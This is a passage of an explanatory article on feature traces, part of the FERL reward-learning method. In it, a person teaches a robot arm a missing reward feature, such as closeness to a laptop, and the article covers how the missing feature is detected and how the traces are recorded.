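# Teaching a robot a missing reward feature with feature traces

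## Reward features and what goes wrong when one is missing

In reward learning, a robot infers the goal of its task from what people do, so nobody has to write the goal out in full beforehand. The robot's planner searches for the motion that scores highest under a reward function, and the learning method changes that function when a person demonstrates the task or pushes the robot off its course. Most of these methods build the reward out of features. A feature is a function that gives each situation a number for one aspect of the task, such as how high the robot holds a cup. The reward can only reflect aspects that some feature measures, and designers cannot list in advance everything that the people around a robot will care about. Feature traces let a person teach the robot features that the designers left out. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced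 them as part of a method called FERL. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2020 and then at a conference on human-robot interaction.

In the running example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and its path runs over a laptop. A person at the table pushes the arm aside because a spill would ruin the laptop. The robot's reward has two features, the height of the gripper above the table and the angle of the cup, and neither involves the laptop.

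### The reward as a weighted sum

A *state* s is the list of numbers that describes the scene at one moment, such as the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects on the table. A *trajectory* τ is the sequence of states from the start of a motion to its end. A feature φ takes a state and returns a number. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer journal version of the work, ran the example on a real arm with seven joints. There the height feature is the vertical distance from table to gripper. The cup feature is zero when the cup stands upright and grows as it tips. The missing feature measures closeness to the laptop:

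φ_laptop(s) = max(0.3 − d(s), 0)

Here d(s) is the horizontal distance in metres between the gripper and the laptop. The feature is 0.3 directly above the laptop's centre, decreases as the gripper moves away, and is zero at 30 centimetres and beyond, whatever the height of the arm.

Summing a feature over all the states of a trajectory gives its total, Φ(τ). The reward multiplies each total by a weight and adds up the results:

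R(τ) = θᵀΦ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …

The planner keeps a feature's value high if its weight is positive and low if its weight is negative. Some papers treat the sum as a cost to minimise, which flips the signs. Once the features are in place, learning what a person wants means finding a few weights, two in the example.

That is few enough for a single push. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe the update rule that FERL also uses, which goes back to a conference paper of 2017. A push acts at one moment only, so the robot first extends it to the rest of the motion. It bends the planned trajectory τ into a new one, τ_H, which keeps the old start and end, passes through the point to which the hand moved the arm, and carries the neighbouring states smoothly along. Then it compares the feature totals of the two:

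θ_new = θ + α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

The step size α sets how much one push can change the weights. A feature gains weight if the person's push raised it and loses weight if the push lowered it. For example, if five states of the plan lie 40 centimetres above the table and the person presses the arm down by 10 centimetres in each, the height total falls by 0.5 metres. With α at 1, the weight on height also falls by 0.5, and the planner now prefers lower paths.

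A correction changes the reward and not just the path, so it also affects parts of the motion that the person never touched. Losey and colleagues give the example of a simple robot that has to pass two obstacles. When a person pushes it away from one, it plans a new path that stays farther from both.

### A push that the features cannot explain

Now the person pushes sideways to get the cup off the laptop. Suppose, for simplicity, that five states lie right above the laptop's centre and end up 25 centimetres to the side. If the robot had the laptop feature, that feature's total would fall by 1.25. But hardly anyone can push a seven-jointed arm in a straight line, so the gripper also sinks by 2 centimetres and the cup tips a little. The height total falls by 0.1. Without the laptop feature, the update rule can use only the dip and the tilt. It lowers the weight on height and makes the reward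 a bit more tolerant of tilting, so the new plan runs slightly lower and still crosses the laptop. If the person pushes again, the weights move even further from what she meant.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this failure on a robot arm. The only feature in the reward was distance to the table, but the person pushed the arm to keep a coffee mug upright. The standard update attributed her pushes to the table distance, so that feature's weight took on values nobody had intended and the arm began to oscillate.

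Even when no feature is missing, a push can change features the person didn't mean to change. Someone who moves the cup closer to the table may turn it by accident, so Losey and colleagues also propose a version of their rule that updates only the feature the person most likely meant to change. This doesn't help with the laptop, because the rule can only choose among the features it has, and in the made-up case it would choose height. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, list what else happens when someone drags an arm away from a laptop: the arm also moves away from the table's edge, its path gets longer and its posture changes. A robot could mistake any of these for the reason the person moved the arm.

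Keeping track of uncertainty does not solve the problem either. A robot can assign a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of choosing one best guess, but all of these settings use the same features. Bobu and colleagues observed in 2020 that such a method finds which hypothesis is most likely to be correct, but not whether any of them is. They also pointed out that the problem isn't limited to short lists of hand-made features. Any finite set of features is a selection from infinitely many functions of the state, so even a richer model can lack the one that a particular person has in mind.

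### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

To call a push badly explained, one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one in this field is the noisily rational model, in which the probability of a trajectory grows with the exponential of its reward:

P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β R(τ)) / ∫ exp(β R(τ′)) dτ′

The integral runs over all the trajectories τ′ that the person could have chosen, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Under this model, good trajectories are likely, but poor ones remain possible because people make mistakes. β sets how closely behaviour follows the reward. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches one. If there are just two trajectories, their rewards differ by 2, and β is 1, the person picks the better one about 88 per cent of the time. In FERL, a low estimate of β is the warning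 sign that a feature is missing.

The update rule for pushes follows from a version of this model. Losey and colleagues approximate the log-probability of the bent trajectory by the reward it gains over the plan, θᵀ(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)), ignoring terms that don't involve the weights. They then subtract a penalty, ‖θ_new − θ‖²/2α, for moving far from the old weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule exactly.

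Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, applies the same reasoning to demonstrations, full trajectories in which a person shows how to do the whole task. The learner looks for the weights that make the set D of demonstrations most probable:

θ̂ = argmax_θ Σ_{τ∈D} log P(τ | θ)

Maximum entropy IRL, which dates from 2008, fixes β at 1. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real arm, so the algorithm generates sample trajectories that score well under its current reward. It compares their average feature totals with those of the demonstrations, adjusts the weights to shrink the difference, and repeats until the totals roughly agree.

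### Two older answers

Designers can write a missing feature themselves if they know what is missing, and much of the older literature depends on their doing so. Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) notes that most IRL algorithms assume a reward that is linear in predefined features, and that the result depends heavily on which features the designer picks. Hand-engineering is also slow. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, mentions a hand-engineered cost function for an off-road robot that had taken weeks of tuning in the field. A designer in a laboratory also cannot know what a particular household will want the arm to do around its belongings.

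With deep IRL, the designer doesn't have to specify the features. A neural network learns from demonstrations to map the raw state, the unprocessed positions of joints and objects, directly to a reward, and any features it needs have to form inside the network. Bobu and colleagues used the maximum entropy version of this approach, ME-IRL, as the baseline for testing FERL. Their ME-IRL network takes 27 coordinates as input and has two layers of 128 units, which gives it roughly 20,000 adjustable parameters, compared with two in the linear reward.

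A few demonstrations are not enough to determine a reward learned from raw coordinates. Suppose the person carries the cup around the laptop in a wide arc and holds it upright. She may want to protect the laptop, or she may only care about keeping the cup upright or like curved paths. The demonstration is consistent with all of these. A network on raw coordinates can express every such reward, and also stranger ones, such as a bonus for keeping the gripper in the right half of the table, away from the laptop. The fit depends only on the trajectories the person demonstrated and those the algorithm sampled for comparison. In regions that none of these trajectories visited, the network can return almost any value without worsening the fit.

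Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which trajectory is best. But the bonus for the right half of the table becomes wrong as soon as someone moves the laptop. More demonstrations can rule it out if they are varied enough, but each one takes effort, and the number needed grows with the number of coordinates in the state.

Some researchers took a middle course and built explicit features from demonstrations. In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues published a method that trains a classifier to distinguish states on the planner's path from states on the demonstrated path, then adds the classifier's output to the reward as a new feature. On overhead photographs of terrain, the first feature it learned was mostly a road detector. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) builds features as logical conjunctions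 of simpler components. In their own comparison on a simulated highway, Levine and colleagues report that their method mispredicted a law-abiding driver 22.9 per cent of the time, against 27.2 per cent for the classifier method, which was overwhelmed by irrelevant features. All of these methods still need someone to supply the base features, and Choi and Kim's method even assumes that the expert's list already includes everything relevant.

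### Asking about the feature itself

FERL changes the kind of data the person gives. A demonstration combines information about which aspects of the task matter and how much each one matters, and the learner has to separate the two. But the person who pushed the arm presumably knows what bothered her, so Bobu and colleagues have the robot ask her to show that one aspect by itself. She places the gripper above the laptop, where closeness is highest, and leads it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The recording is a feature trace, a sequence of states along which the value of one feature falls from high to low. It doesn't have to end where the cup should go, and it doesn't show how much closeness to the laptop matters compared with the height of the arm.

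A neural network learns the laptop feature from several such traces. The reward is then a weighted sum of three features instead of two. The robot can now learn from the original push, which lowers the laptop total far more than the height total. The update rule can therefore give the laptop feature a clearly negative weight, and the planner routes the cup around the laptop.

The method still uses a network, but the network's task is easier because it only has to capture one aspect of the scene, and the person has supplied data about exactly that aspect. The method requires more of the person, who has to know which aspect she was correcting and be able to guide the arm from high to low values of it. Moving the arm also cannot express every preference. Ngui and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a cup on the table kept away from a laptop, where moving the arm doesn't change the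 distance between them. Their October 2026 paper builds on FERL by adding environment traces, in which the person moves the objects while the robot's motion stays fixed.

The job as a whole runs in this order:

1. Notice the gap. The person pushes the arm, and the robot checks whether its current features can account for the push.
2. Record traces. If they can't, the person guides the arm several times from states where the missing feature is strong to states where it is weak.
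3. Fit the feature. A neural network learns to give earlier states in each trace higher values than later ones.
4. Judge whether the traces suffice, and record more if the learned feature is still poor.
5. Choose the network's inputs. Some of the raw numbers may vary along with the feature by accident, and leaving them out can improve the fit.
6. Add the feature to the reward with a weight of zero, return to the original push to set the weight, and replan.
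7. Test the new reward on states and motions that the traces did not cover.

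## Detecting a missing feature and deciding how to teach it

The person has pushed the cup away from the laptop, and the robot has to work out whether its two features, height and cup angle, explain the push. FERL judges this by how much effort the person used. Someone who wants the arm lower will press it down, because that is the easiest way to lower it. If a much gentler push would have changed height and cup angle by the same amount, the person was probably trying to change something else. FERL adopted this idea from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) as its test for a missing feature.

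### From a push to a confidence value

1. Measure the push. Write u for the list of torques it puts on the arm's joints and ‖u‖² for the sum of their squares. FERL records the arm's deviation from its plan a hundred times a second and uses only the first reading for this test.
2. Bend the planned trajectory τ into τ_H, just as for a weight update, and compute the feature totals Φ(τ_H).
3. Search for the smallest push u* that would have led to the same totals.
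4. Compute the confidence, with a constant c:

β = c / (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

5. Compare β with a threshold. If it is below 0.1, the robot pauses and asks the person to teach it a feature. Otherwise it updates its weights straight away.

For example, let c be 1. Suppose the person pushes the arm sideways with a squared size of 16, leaving height and tilt unchanged. Not pushing would have had the same effect on the features, so the smallest equivalent push is 0, β is 1/(16 − 0) = 0.0625, and the robot asks for feature traces. If she instead presses the arm down with a squared size of 16, and the gentlest push that lowers it as much has a squared size of 14, then β is 1/(16 − 14) = 0.5 and the robot only updates its weights. In practice, a sideways push would also lower the gripper a little, but a much gentler push could have done that, so β would stay low.

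The formula follows from the noisily rational model with one simplifying assumption. Ideally the robot would estimate β and the weights together, but that takes too long while a person is holding the arm. Bobu and colleagues therefore assume that she first decides which feature values she wants and then looks for an easy push that produces them. All the pushes the robot compares then lead to the same feature values, so the weights cancel and only effort remains. After an approximation of the normalising integral, the log-probability of the push is, apart from terms without β,

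(k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

where k is the number of torques and λ is the price the model puts on effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula above with c = k/2λ. In the 2018 version λ drops out, so c would be 3.5 for an arm with seven joints. FERL's journal paper states only that β is proportional to the fraction, so the threshold of 0.1 has no meaning apart from the constant and the units of torque behind it.

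The formula also uses the difference between the squares, not their ratio, so β depends on how hard the person pushes. If she presses down three times as hard and the features respond in proportion, the squared sizes grow to 144 and 126, β falls to 0.056, and the robot asks for a feature it already has. A light sideways nudge with a squared size of 4 gives a β of 0.25, and the robot treats it as an ordinary correction. Bobu and colleagues write that they did not tune the threshold extensively. Their experiments with FERL measure how good the features and rewards are once the robot has asked, not how often it asks when it shouldn't.

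### What happened when people pushed a real arm

The evidence that β separates the two cases comes from the 2018 paper. Its 2020 journal version reports the same experiments with pushes and adds new ones with demonstrations. Twelve people pushed a seven-jointed arm once per run while it carried a cup along a fixed path. The experimenters told them to correct the distance to the table, the distance to the person, or the angle of the cup. The robot learned nothing during this stage. Afterwards, Bobu and colleagues computed what β would have been if the robot had known only some of these features, so they could use the same recorded push both as one the robot could explain and as one it couldn't.

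β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Without it, the values clustered near zero. With it, they had a higher average but covered a wide range, because some people pushed more skilfully than others. The unexplained pushes still changed the known features by amounts too large to ignore, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false from them.

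In this work, the robot used β to estimate the probability that its features explained the push, and made a smaller weight update when that probability was low. It did not yet respond to a low β by asking for a new feature. It estimated a separate β for each feature, since people often change more than one by accident. A second study with twelve participants compared this cautious robot with one that always made the full update. The arm carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the robot lacked the feature that participants had to correct. In those tasks, the cautious robot's motions were significantly closer to the desired feature values (p = 0.001). In the other tasks, the two methods performed alike. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the cautious robot, but no difference in how well it completed or understood the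 task.

The conditions were favourable, since ten of the twelve participants had a technical background, all of them saw the desired motion beforehand, and the experimenters had picked features that people find easy to correct. A robot without the cup-angle feature could at best leave its other weights unchanged, because it had no way of learning that the cup should be upright. Bobu and colleagues wanted a robot that could also identify the missing feature, but they doubted that a single push contains enough data for that. In FERL, the robot therefore uses the push only to detect that a feature is missing, then asks for other data to learn it.

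### The same test for a demonstration

If the person shows the whole task instead of pushing, there is more time to calculate. Bobu and colleagues keep a table of probabilities in this case, with one entry for every combination of weights θ and confidence β on a grid. Each demonstration τ updates the table by Bayes' rule:

b_new(θ, β) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

Every weight vector θ must have the same length. Otherwise, doubling θ and halving β would give the same predictions, and the value of β would be meaningless. A set of 1,500 alternative trajectories, generated by optimising randomly chosen rewards, is used to approximate the integral in P(τ | θ, β). If the most probable β is below the threshold for every setting of the weights, the robot reports that it can't explain the demonstration.

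A made-up example shows why this works. The robot has one feature, its weight is either +1 or −1, and β is either 0 or 2. The person chooses between three paths with feature totals of 1, 0 and −1, and takes the middle one, which is best under neither weight. Whichever weight is correct, the model gives that path a probability of one third at β = 0 and only about 12 per cent at β = 2. If all four combinations of weight and β were equally likely at first, β = 0 now has a probability of 74 per cent, and the two weights are still equally likely. Had she taken the first path instead, the most likely combination would be weight +1 with β = 2, at 56 per cent, and a second demonstration of the same path would raise that to 77 per cent.

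Bobu and colleagues tried the test on twelve people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and closeness to a laptop. When the participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct weights, and the other two had come too close to the laptop. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the probability was spread evenly over all the weights and concentrated at the lowest values of β.

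### Clumsy pushes and convenient explanations

The test measures wasted effort, which can have causes other than a missing feature. If the person's hand slips sideways during the downward push whose smallest equivalent is 14, the slip adds 14 to the push's squared size of 16. The total is then 30, β is 1/(30 − 14) = 0.0625, and the robot asks. β would be the same if she had wanted the cup both lower and away from the laptop, so the formula can't distinguish a slip from a second preference.

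The same thing happened with demonstrations. One group of participants had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for that. The feature adds up the distance to the table over the whole motion, so the best path drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt more natural. Although the robot's feature set was complete, it could not clearly identify what the person wanted from the one demonstration that Bobu and colleagues singled out. It could clearly identify the table feature only from all twelve demonstrations together. In FERL, such a false alarm would lead the person to record traces for a feature that the robot already has.

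The opposite error is harder to notice because the robot is confident in its mistake. In another run, participants again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop too. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. When other participants took the shortest route around themselves and ignored the laptop, the robot's confidence was appropriately low. A push can mislead the robot in the same way. If someone lifts the arm straight up to avoid a vase on the table, that push is also the most efficient way to change the height feature, so β is high and the robot learns to carry everything higher.

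Bobu and colleagues defend their method by saying that the robot still infers something reasonable in such cases, since it can do the task using the other feature. That is true as long as the scene doesn't change. If the laptop moves and the person doesn't, the robot will keep its distance from the wrong one.

Raising the threshold catches more missing features but also flags more clumsy pushes. A larger feature set doesn't solve the problem either. Bobu and colleagues expect wrong explanations to become more common as the robot's model becomes more expressive, because almost any single input will then fit some hypothesis. The only remedy they see is much more input, and more varied input, until no one hypothesis can account for all of it. This also affects FERL, because each feature people teach the robot gives it another way to explain away the next missing one.

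### When only the weight is in doubt

A robot can also behave wrongly because it has the right feature but doesn't know how much the feature matters. Suppose it has the laptop feature, but nobody has ever corrected it near a laptop, so the feature's weight could be anything. A push straight away from the laptop efficiently changes a feature the robot already knows, so β comes out high and the robot needs only an ordinary weight update.

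When a weight is undetermined, the table of probabilities shows several plausible settings of the weights at a reasonable β, whereas when a feature is missing, the probability spreads over all the weights at the lowest β. One demonstration may not be enough to tell the two cases apart, but more usually help. In the experiments above, twelve demonstrations of the table task concentrated the probability on the correct weights. Twelve demonstrations of the first body-avoiding task moved even more of the probability to the lowest β, because no amount of data could make the three available features fit.

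The two problems call for different questions. If the robot is unsure of a feature's weight, it can show the person two motions that differ mainly in that feature and ask which she prefers. It can't do this for a missing feature because it has no way to measure how motions differ in it. However many paths it asked her to compare, it would only adjust the weights on height and tilt. But if one answer about a weight would be enough, asking for several traces wastes her time.

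Corrections given in words have the same ambiguity. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, in which a language model edits the robot's feature set in response to what the person writes. One of its examples is "Stay even further away from the laptop". Someone who says this to a robot that already avoids the laptop may want more weight on the existing feature rather than a new one. FLEX treats every correction as information about features and ignores what it implies about weights, which the paper lists as a limitation. FLEX also addresses the case where the robot has a feature but the feature is too narrow. For example, a robot may avoid the laptop but still carry coffee over a phone.

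### Choosing how to supply the feature

Once it's clear that a feature is missing, Bobu and colleagues have a person teach it with feature traces, which only require her to get the arm's positions in the right order, for example by closeness to the laptop. The most direct alternative would be to have her rate many positions for closeness and train a network to predict her ratings. The researchers rejected this because the robot would need a very large set of ratings, and because people are unreliable when they have to express preferences as exact numbers.

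She could also give more demonstrations of the whole task, but demonstrations mix up what matters with how much it matters, and they leave out the states that a good motion avoids. Nobody who wants to protect the laptop will demonstrate carrying coffee over the middle of it, yet the feature is strongest there, and a trace starts there. A trace also ranks the states along it, while a demonstration only shows that the trajectory as a whole is good.

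A robot can also learn features from the way people explore its behaviours, which saves them a separate teaching session. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić published a method for this in 2025 called contrastive learning from exploratory actions (CLEA). But such data isn't aimed at the one aspect that made a person push the arm, so it suits preparing a feature set better than filling a gap in the middle of a task.

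*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* makes the most direct case for using language. Demonstrations show a robot how to behave but not why. Someone who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names the object and also gives the reason, which applies to phones and calculators too. The paper concludes that people should specify features in words and use demonstrations to set the weights. Its method, FLEX, first prompts a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) to check whether the current features cover the correction. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code that computes it. It then broadens features that are too narrow and removes those that seem irrelevant.

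The first of these steps replaces the confidence test with the language model's judgement, which also makes mistakes. In 105 trials on a simple grid world, the step that adds features made the wrong edit in 9, by adding a feature needlessly, failing to add one it should have, or getting the feature wrong. On the same grid world, the complete method, FLEX, scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven scenarios, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. ALGAE, an earlier language-based method that can only add features, also scored 1.00 where adding was enough, but dropped to 0.59 where the robot had to extend a feature from a stove to all sources of heat or from one dangerous terrain to others. Twelve people then typed their own corrections for a simulated arm and rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance and for understanding what they meant.

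The experiments compared FLEX with a single unstructured request to the language model, a method that starts from a long list of features and deletes the irrelevant ones, and ALGAE. They did not compare it with feature traces. The results therefore support FLEX over other ways of using language, but leave open whether a sentence teaches a feature better than a trace does.

There is also reason to expect traces to do better than language on some features. People describing the laptop feature in a sentence rarely say how close is too close, so FLEX has to get the distance from somewhere else. The instructions to its language model include a worked example for the arm, a function of the horizontal distance d to an object, max(0.4 − d, 0). This is the formula of the laptop feature in FERL's experiments, with 40 centimetres in place of 30, so the model mostly has to fill in the right object. The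 distance at which a particular person starts to feel uneasy isn't in her sentence, but she shows it in a trace when she stops moving the arm. Shapes are even harder to put into words. Bobu and colleagues used traces to teach a feature that keeps the gripper away from a person, three times as far in front of her as at her side. To teach it, one moves the arm further out in front than to the sides.

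Traces around a laptop don't show that phones matter too, but FLEX can infer this if the scene description lists both as electronic. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a person may not know how to trace something as abstract as comfort, and that hard limits, where a feature jumps from one value to another, are cumbersome to show. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. In the running example, the person knows which object she means and can show with her hand how much room it needs, so a trace is a good choice. If she wanted all electronics kept dry, telling the robot so in a sentence would save her from repeating the lesson for each device. For complex features, Bobu and colleagues suggest combining traces with other kinds of structured input.

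## Recording feature traces

The robot has paused with the coffee and is waiting for feature traces of closeness to the laptop. While the person leads the arm, the robot stores the state at short intervals. Traces contained 31 states on average in the experiments by Bobu and colleagues.

Formally, a feature trace ξ is a sequence of states along which the feature's value never rises:

ξ = (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ), with φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) for all i < j

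Here φ is the feature the person has in mind, which the robot doesn't know yet. The value of φ can stay constant along part of the trace, and small mistakes do little harm because the learning method allows for some errors in the order of the states.

A high value means the feature is strongly present, whether the state is good or bad. The laptop trace runs from bad states to good ones, but a trace for a feature the person wants more of would run from good to bad.

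By default, the robot also assumes that every trace starts at the feature's maximum and ends at its minimum. It needs these assumptions because the order of values within one trace doesn't show how they compare with the values in another. Suppose a person records one trace 10 centimetres above the laptop and another 50 centimetres above it. From the order alone, the robot could learn a feature that falls from 1 to 0 along the low trace but only from 0.2 to 0.1 along the high one. It would then treat carrying coffee high over the laptop as almost harmless. With the assumptions, both traces start and end at the same values, so the robot learns that height makes no difference.

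The person has to choose the end of a trace with care. If she stops 15 centimetres from the laptop on the left and 30 centimetres from it on the right, the robot treats both places as equally free of the feature, and it will later pass closer on the left. She should stop where she no longer minds the cup being, even if stopping sooner would be more convenient.

### Traces for six features

Bobu and colleagues recorded traces for six features on a real robot arm. They made 20 traces each for most features, and 40 each for the laptop in a new position and the region between two objects.

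| Feature | Where to start | Where to stop | What to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | High above the table | At the table | Starting position |
| Tilt of the cup | Cup upside down | Cup upright | Starting position of the arm |
| Closeness to the laptop | Above the laptop's centre | 30 centimetres away horizontally | Direction and height |
| Closeness to a laptop in a new position | Above the laptop's centre | 30 centimetres away horizontally | Direction, height and the laptop's position |
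| Closeness to a person | Right in front of the person | On an imagined ellipse around the person | Direction |
| Region between two objects | Above an object, or on the line between the two | About 20 centimetres away | Direction, height and type of trace |

For the table feature, the person should start every trace at about the same height because the robot will treat the starts as equal. She can vary where over the table she begins.

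The cup feature is 1 − u, where u is the vertical component of the direction the gripper points. It is 0 for an upright cup, 1 for a cup on its side and 2 for an upside-down cup. The person therefore starts with the gripper upside down and turns it, or moves the arm, until the gripper points up. She doesn't need a cup or coffee, since the feature depends only on the gripper.

In the fourth case, the researchers tested the laptop feature with the laptop in a position not used during teaching. If the laptop stays in one spot while the person records traces, ranking the states by closeness to the laptop gives the same order as ranking them by closeness to that spot on the table. The robot can't distinguish between the two features, so the person has to move the laptop between traces.

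The papers call the feature for closeness to a person *proxemics*. Its formula is:

φ_person(s) = max(0.3 − √((y/3)² + x²), 0)

Here y is the gripper's distance in front of the person and x is its distance to the side, both in metres. The feature reaches zero at 30 centimetres to the side and 90 centimetres in front. Because all the traces end at the same low value, the robot learns from the longer ones towards the front that the feature fades more slowly there.

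Bobu and colleagues note that their traces met the assumptions only approximately. The robot still learned features close to the intended formulas in most cases.

### Why copies of a trace add nothing

Bobu and colleagues pointed out in the original FERL paper that recording the same trace ten times is no better than recording it once. The robot learns by comparing states, and ten copies only repeat the same comparisons. The copies also share one start and one end, so assuming that all starts have equal values only equates a state's value with itself.

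Suppose the person guides the gripper to the right, starting at the laptop. Each step takes it farther from the laptop, but also farther to the right. A feature that measures only how far left the gripper is would rank these states in the same order as closeness to the laptop. Repeating the trace could not rule that feature out, but a single trace to the left would. Similarly, starting at different heights rules out features that depend on height, and holding the arm in different postures rules out features that depend on where its elbow is.

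The traces have to differ in the things that shouldn't matter, but they don't have to cover the whole space. This is easy when the feature is closeness to an object, because the person can go round it. For features that are harder to picture, Bobu and colleagues propose, as untested future work, that the robot could choose the starting positions. It would fit several versions of the feature while the person records, then ask for the next trace from a state where those versions give different values.

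### Traces that start or end partway

The region between two objects needs more than the default assumptions. The person wants the robot to stay away from the space above both objects and, to a lesser extent, from the gap between them. If she moves the gripper straight from one object to the other, the feature falls on the way to the gap and rises again afterwards, so the recording isn't a valid trace. Bobu and colleagues list three ways of teaching the gap:

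- Start above one object, move towards the other, then turn off at a right angle to the line between them. The value never rises on the way, so the default assumptions hold.
- Start on the line and move away from it at a right angle, and tell the robot that the start is below the maximum.
- Move along the line, at different heights in different traces, and tell the robot that the start and the end have the same value.

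The trace that turns off gives only a ranking: the space above the object comes first, then the gap, then the area outside. To specify how much less the gap matters, the person using FERL can add a *relative value* to either end of a trace. The relative value is normally 1 at the start (v₀) and 0 at the end (vₙ). Both values are fractions of the feature's range, the difference between its maximum and minimum. Because people find decimals awkward, they enter a percentage from 0 to 100.

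The 2022 paper explains this with a value of 0.3. If v₀ is 0.3, the trace starts at a point 30 per cent of the range above the minimum, which is 70 per cent below the maximum. If vₙ is 0.3, the trace ends 30 per cent above the minimum. During training, the robot shifts the values that its network gives to the start and the end:

φ(s₀)′ = φ(s₀) + (1 − v₀) · φ_range

φ(sₙ)′ = φ(sₙ) − vₙ · φ_range

The robot then trains the network to make the shifted starts of all traces equal, and likewise the shifted ends. For example, if a feature runs from 0 to 1, an ordinary start should have the value 1, and its shift is zero. A start with v₀ = 0.3 should have the value 0.3, and adding 0.7 also gives 1. If the network outputs 0.5 for that start, the shifted value is 1.2, and training lowers it. For the gap between the objects, a person who minds it 60 per cent as much as the space above them would enter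 60 for the start, and the robot would add 0.4.

The original version of FERL used a rating from 0 to 10 and different shifts. It subtracted the rating, as a fraction, from the value of the start and added one minus that fraction to the value of the end. For a feature that runs from 0 to 1, both versions give the same comparisons between starts and between ends because their shifts differ only by a constant, which cancels out. The 2022 version also works for features on other scales.

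Relative values bring back some of the numerical rating that traces were meant to avoid, but the person gives at most two numbers per trace, instead of the roughly thirty needed to rate every state. Most features don't require any numbers.

### Moving a real, simulated or virtual arm

Bobu and colleagues recommend guiding the arm by hand for household and small industrial robots, and remote control or simulation for larger ones.

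The best recent evidence on hand guiding comes from studies of full demonstrations, not feature traces. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) compared hand guiding with two kinds of remote control, a virtual reality controller and a spacemouse (a small desktop device for steering in three dimensions). The twelve participants, all computer science or engineering students, needed less practice to feel confident with hand guiding (p = 0.038) and rated it the most intuitive, but they preferred remote control for collecting large amounts of data. Hand guiding is tiring, and the robot has to replay each motion afterwards so that researchers can record the commands that produce it. These drawbacks matter little for feature traces, because a person records perhaps ten or twenty short ones and FERL uses only the states, not the commands.

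Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach a robot to pick up a peg, use a measuring probe and wrap a cable. Depending on the task, demonstrations took an average of 17 to 24 seconds when people guided the arm by hand, 26 to 65 seconds with a joystick, and 38 to 75 seconds with hand gestures. All eight found hand guiding the easiest, but when the robot replayed the peg task, it succeeded 99 per cent of the time after joystick teaching and 88 per cent after hand guiding. Vanc and colleagues note that hand guiding requires safe access to the robot, motors that hold up the arm's weight, and a person physically able to move it.

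Dragging a simulated arm with a mouse removes these requirements but makes precise movement difficult. Participants in FERL's user study had to work this way because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real robot. They used on-screen buttons to record, save and discard traces. Several said they knew which traces they wanted to give but struggled to produce them with a mouse. Part of the problem is that the person has to judge distances in three dimensions from a flat screen, which gives little sense of depth.

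In extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality, a person can walk up to a virtual arm and take hold of it. *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2024) tests whether traces recorded this way are as good as traces from a physical robot. With its RADER system, the person wears a headset and moves the arm either by grabbing a segment and turning the joint that holds it, or by dragging a ball at the gripper while the software works out the joint angles.

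The researchers used a Meta Quest 3 headset and a UR5e, a common industrial arm, in virtual and physical versions with matching layouts. They collected 20 traces for each of three features from FERL's experiments: height above the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person. In each of ten trials per feature, they drew ten of the traces at random, trained a network the same size as FERL's, and measured the mean squared error between the learned feature and the intended formula.

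The virtual and physical arms gave comparable errors for the table feature and very similar errors for closeness to a person. For the laptop, the average error was lower with the virtual arm. With both arms, the robot learned to avoid a wider area around the person than the formula prescribes. Ngui and colleagues think this reflects how much distance the person recording the traces wanted.

The researchers attribute the better laptop result partly to a visual aid. The headset showed a translucent column rising from the laptop, so the person could see whether the gripper was directly above it. This was hard to judge with the physical robot when the gripper was high up. A pole or a hanging string might help just as much beside a real arm.

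The physical robot was also at a disadvantage because it sensed pushes only at its end, so people couldn't move its joints one by one, as they could in the headset or on an arm that gives way at every joint. The results show that a virtual arm can produce traces about as useful as those from this physical setup, but the researchers made all the traces themselves, so people without their experience might not do as well.

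The stronger argument for extended reality is safety. A trace for something the person wants to avoid starts in the worst possible state, such as with a cup over a laptop or a gripper right in front of someone's face. A virtual arm can't break anything or hurt anyone. If the arm is real, the person teaching the laptop feature can at least empty the cup first.

### Features that are hard to trace

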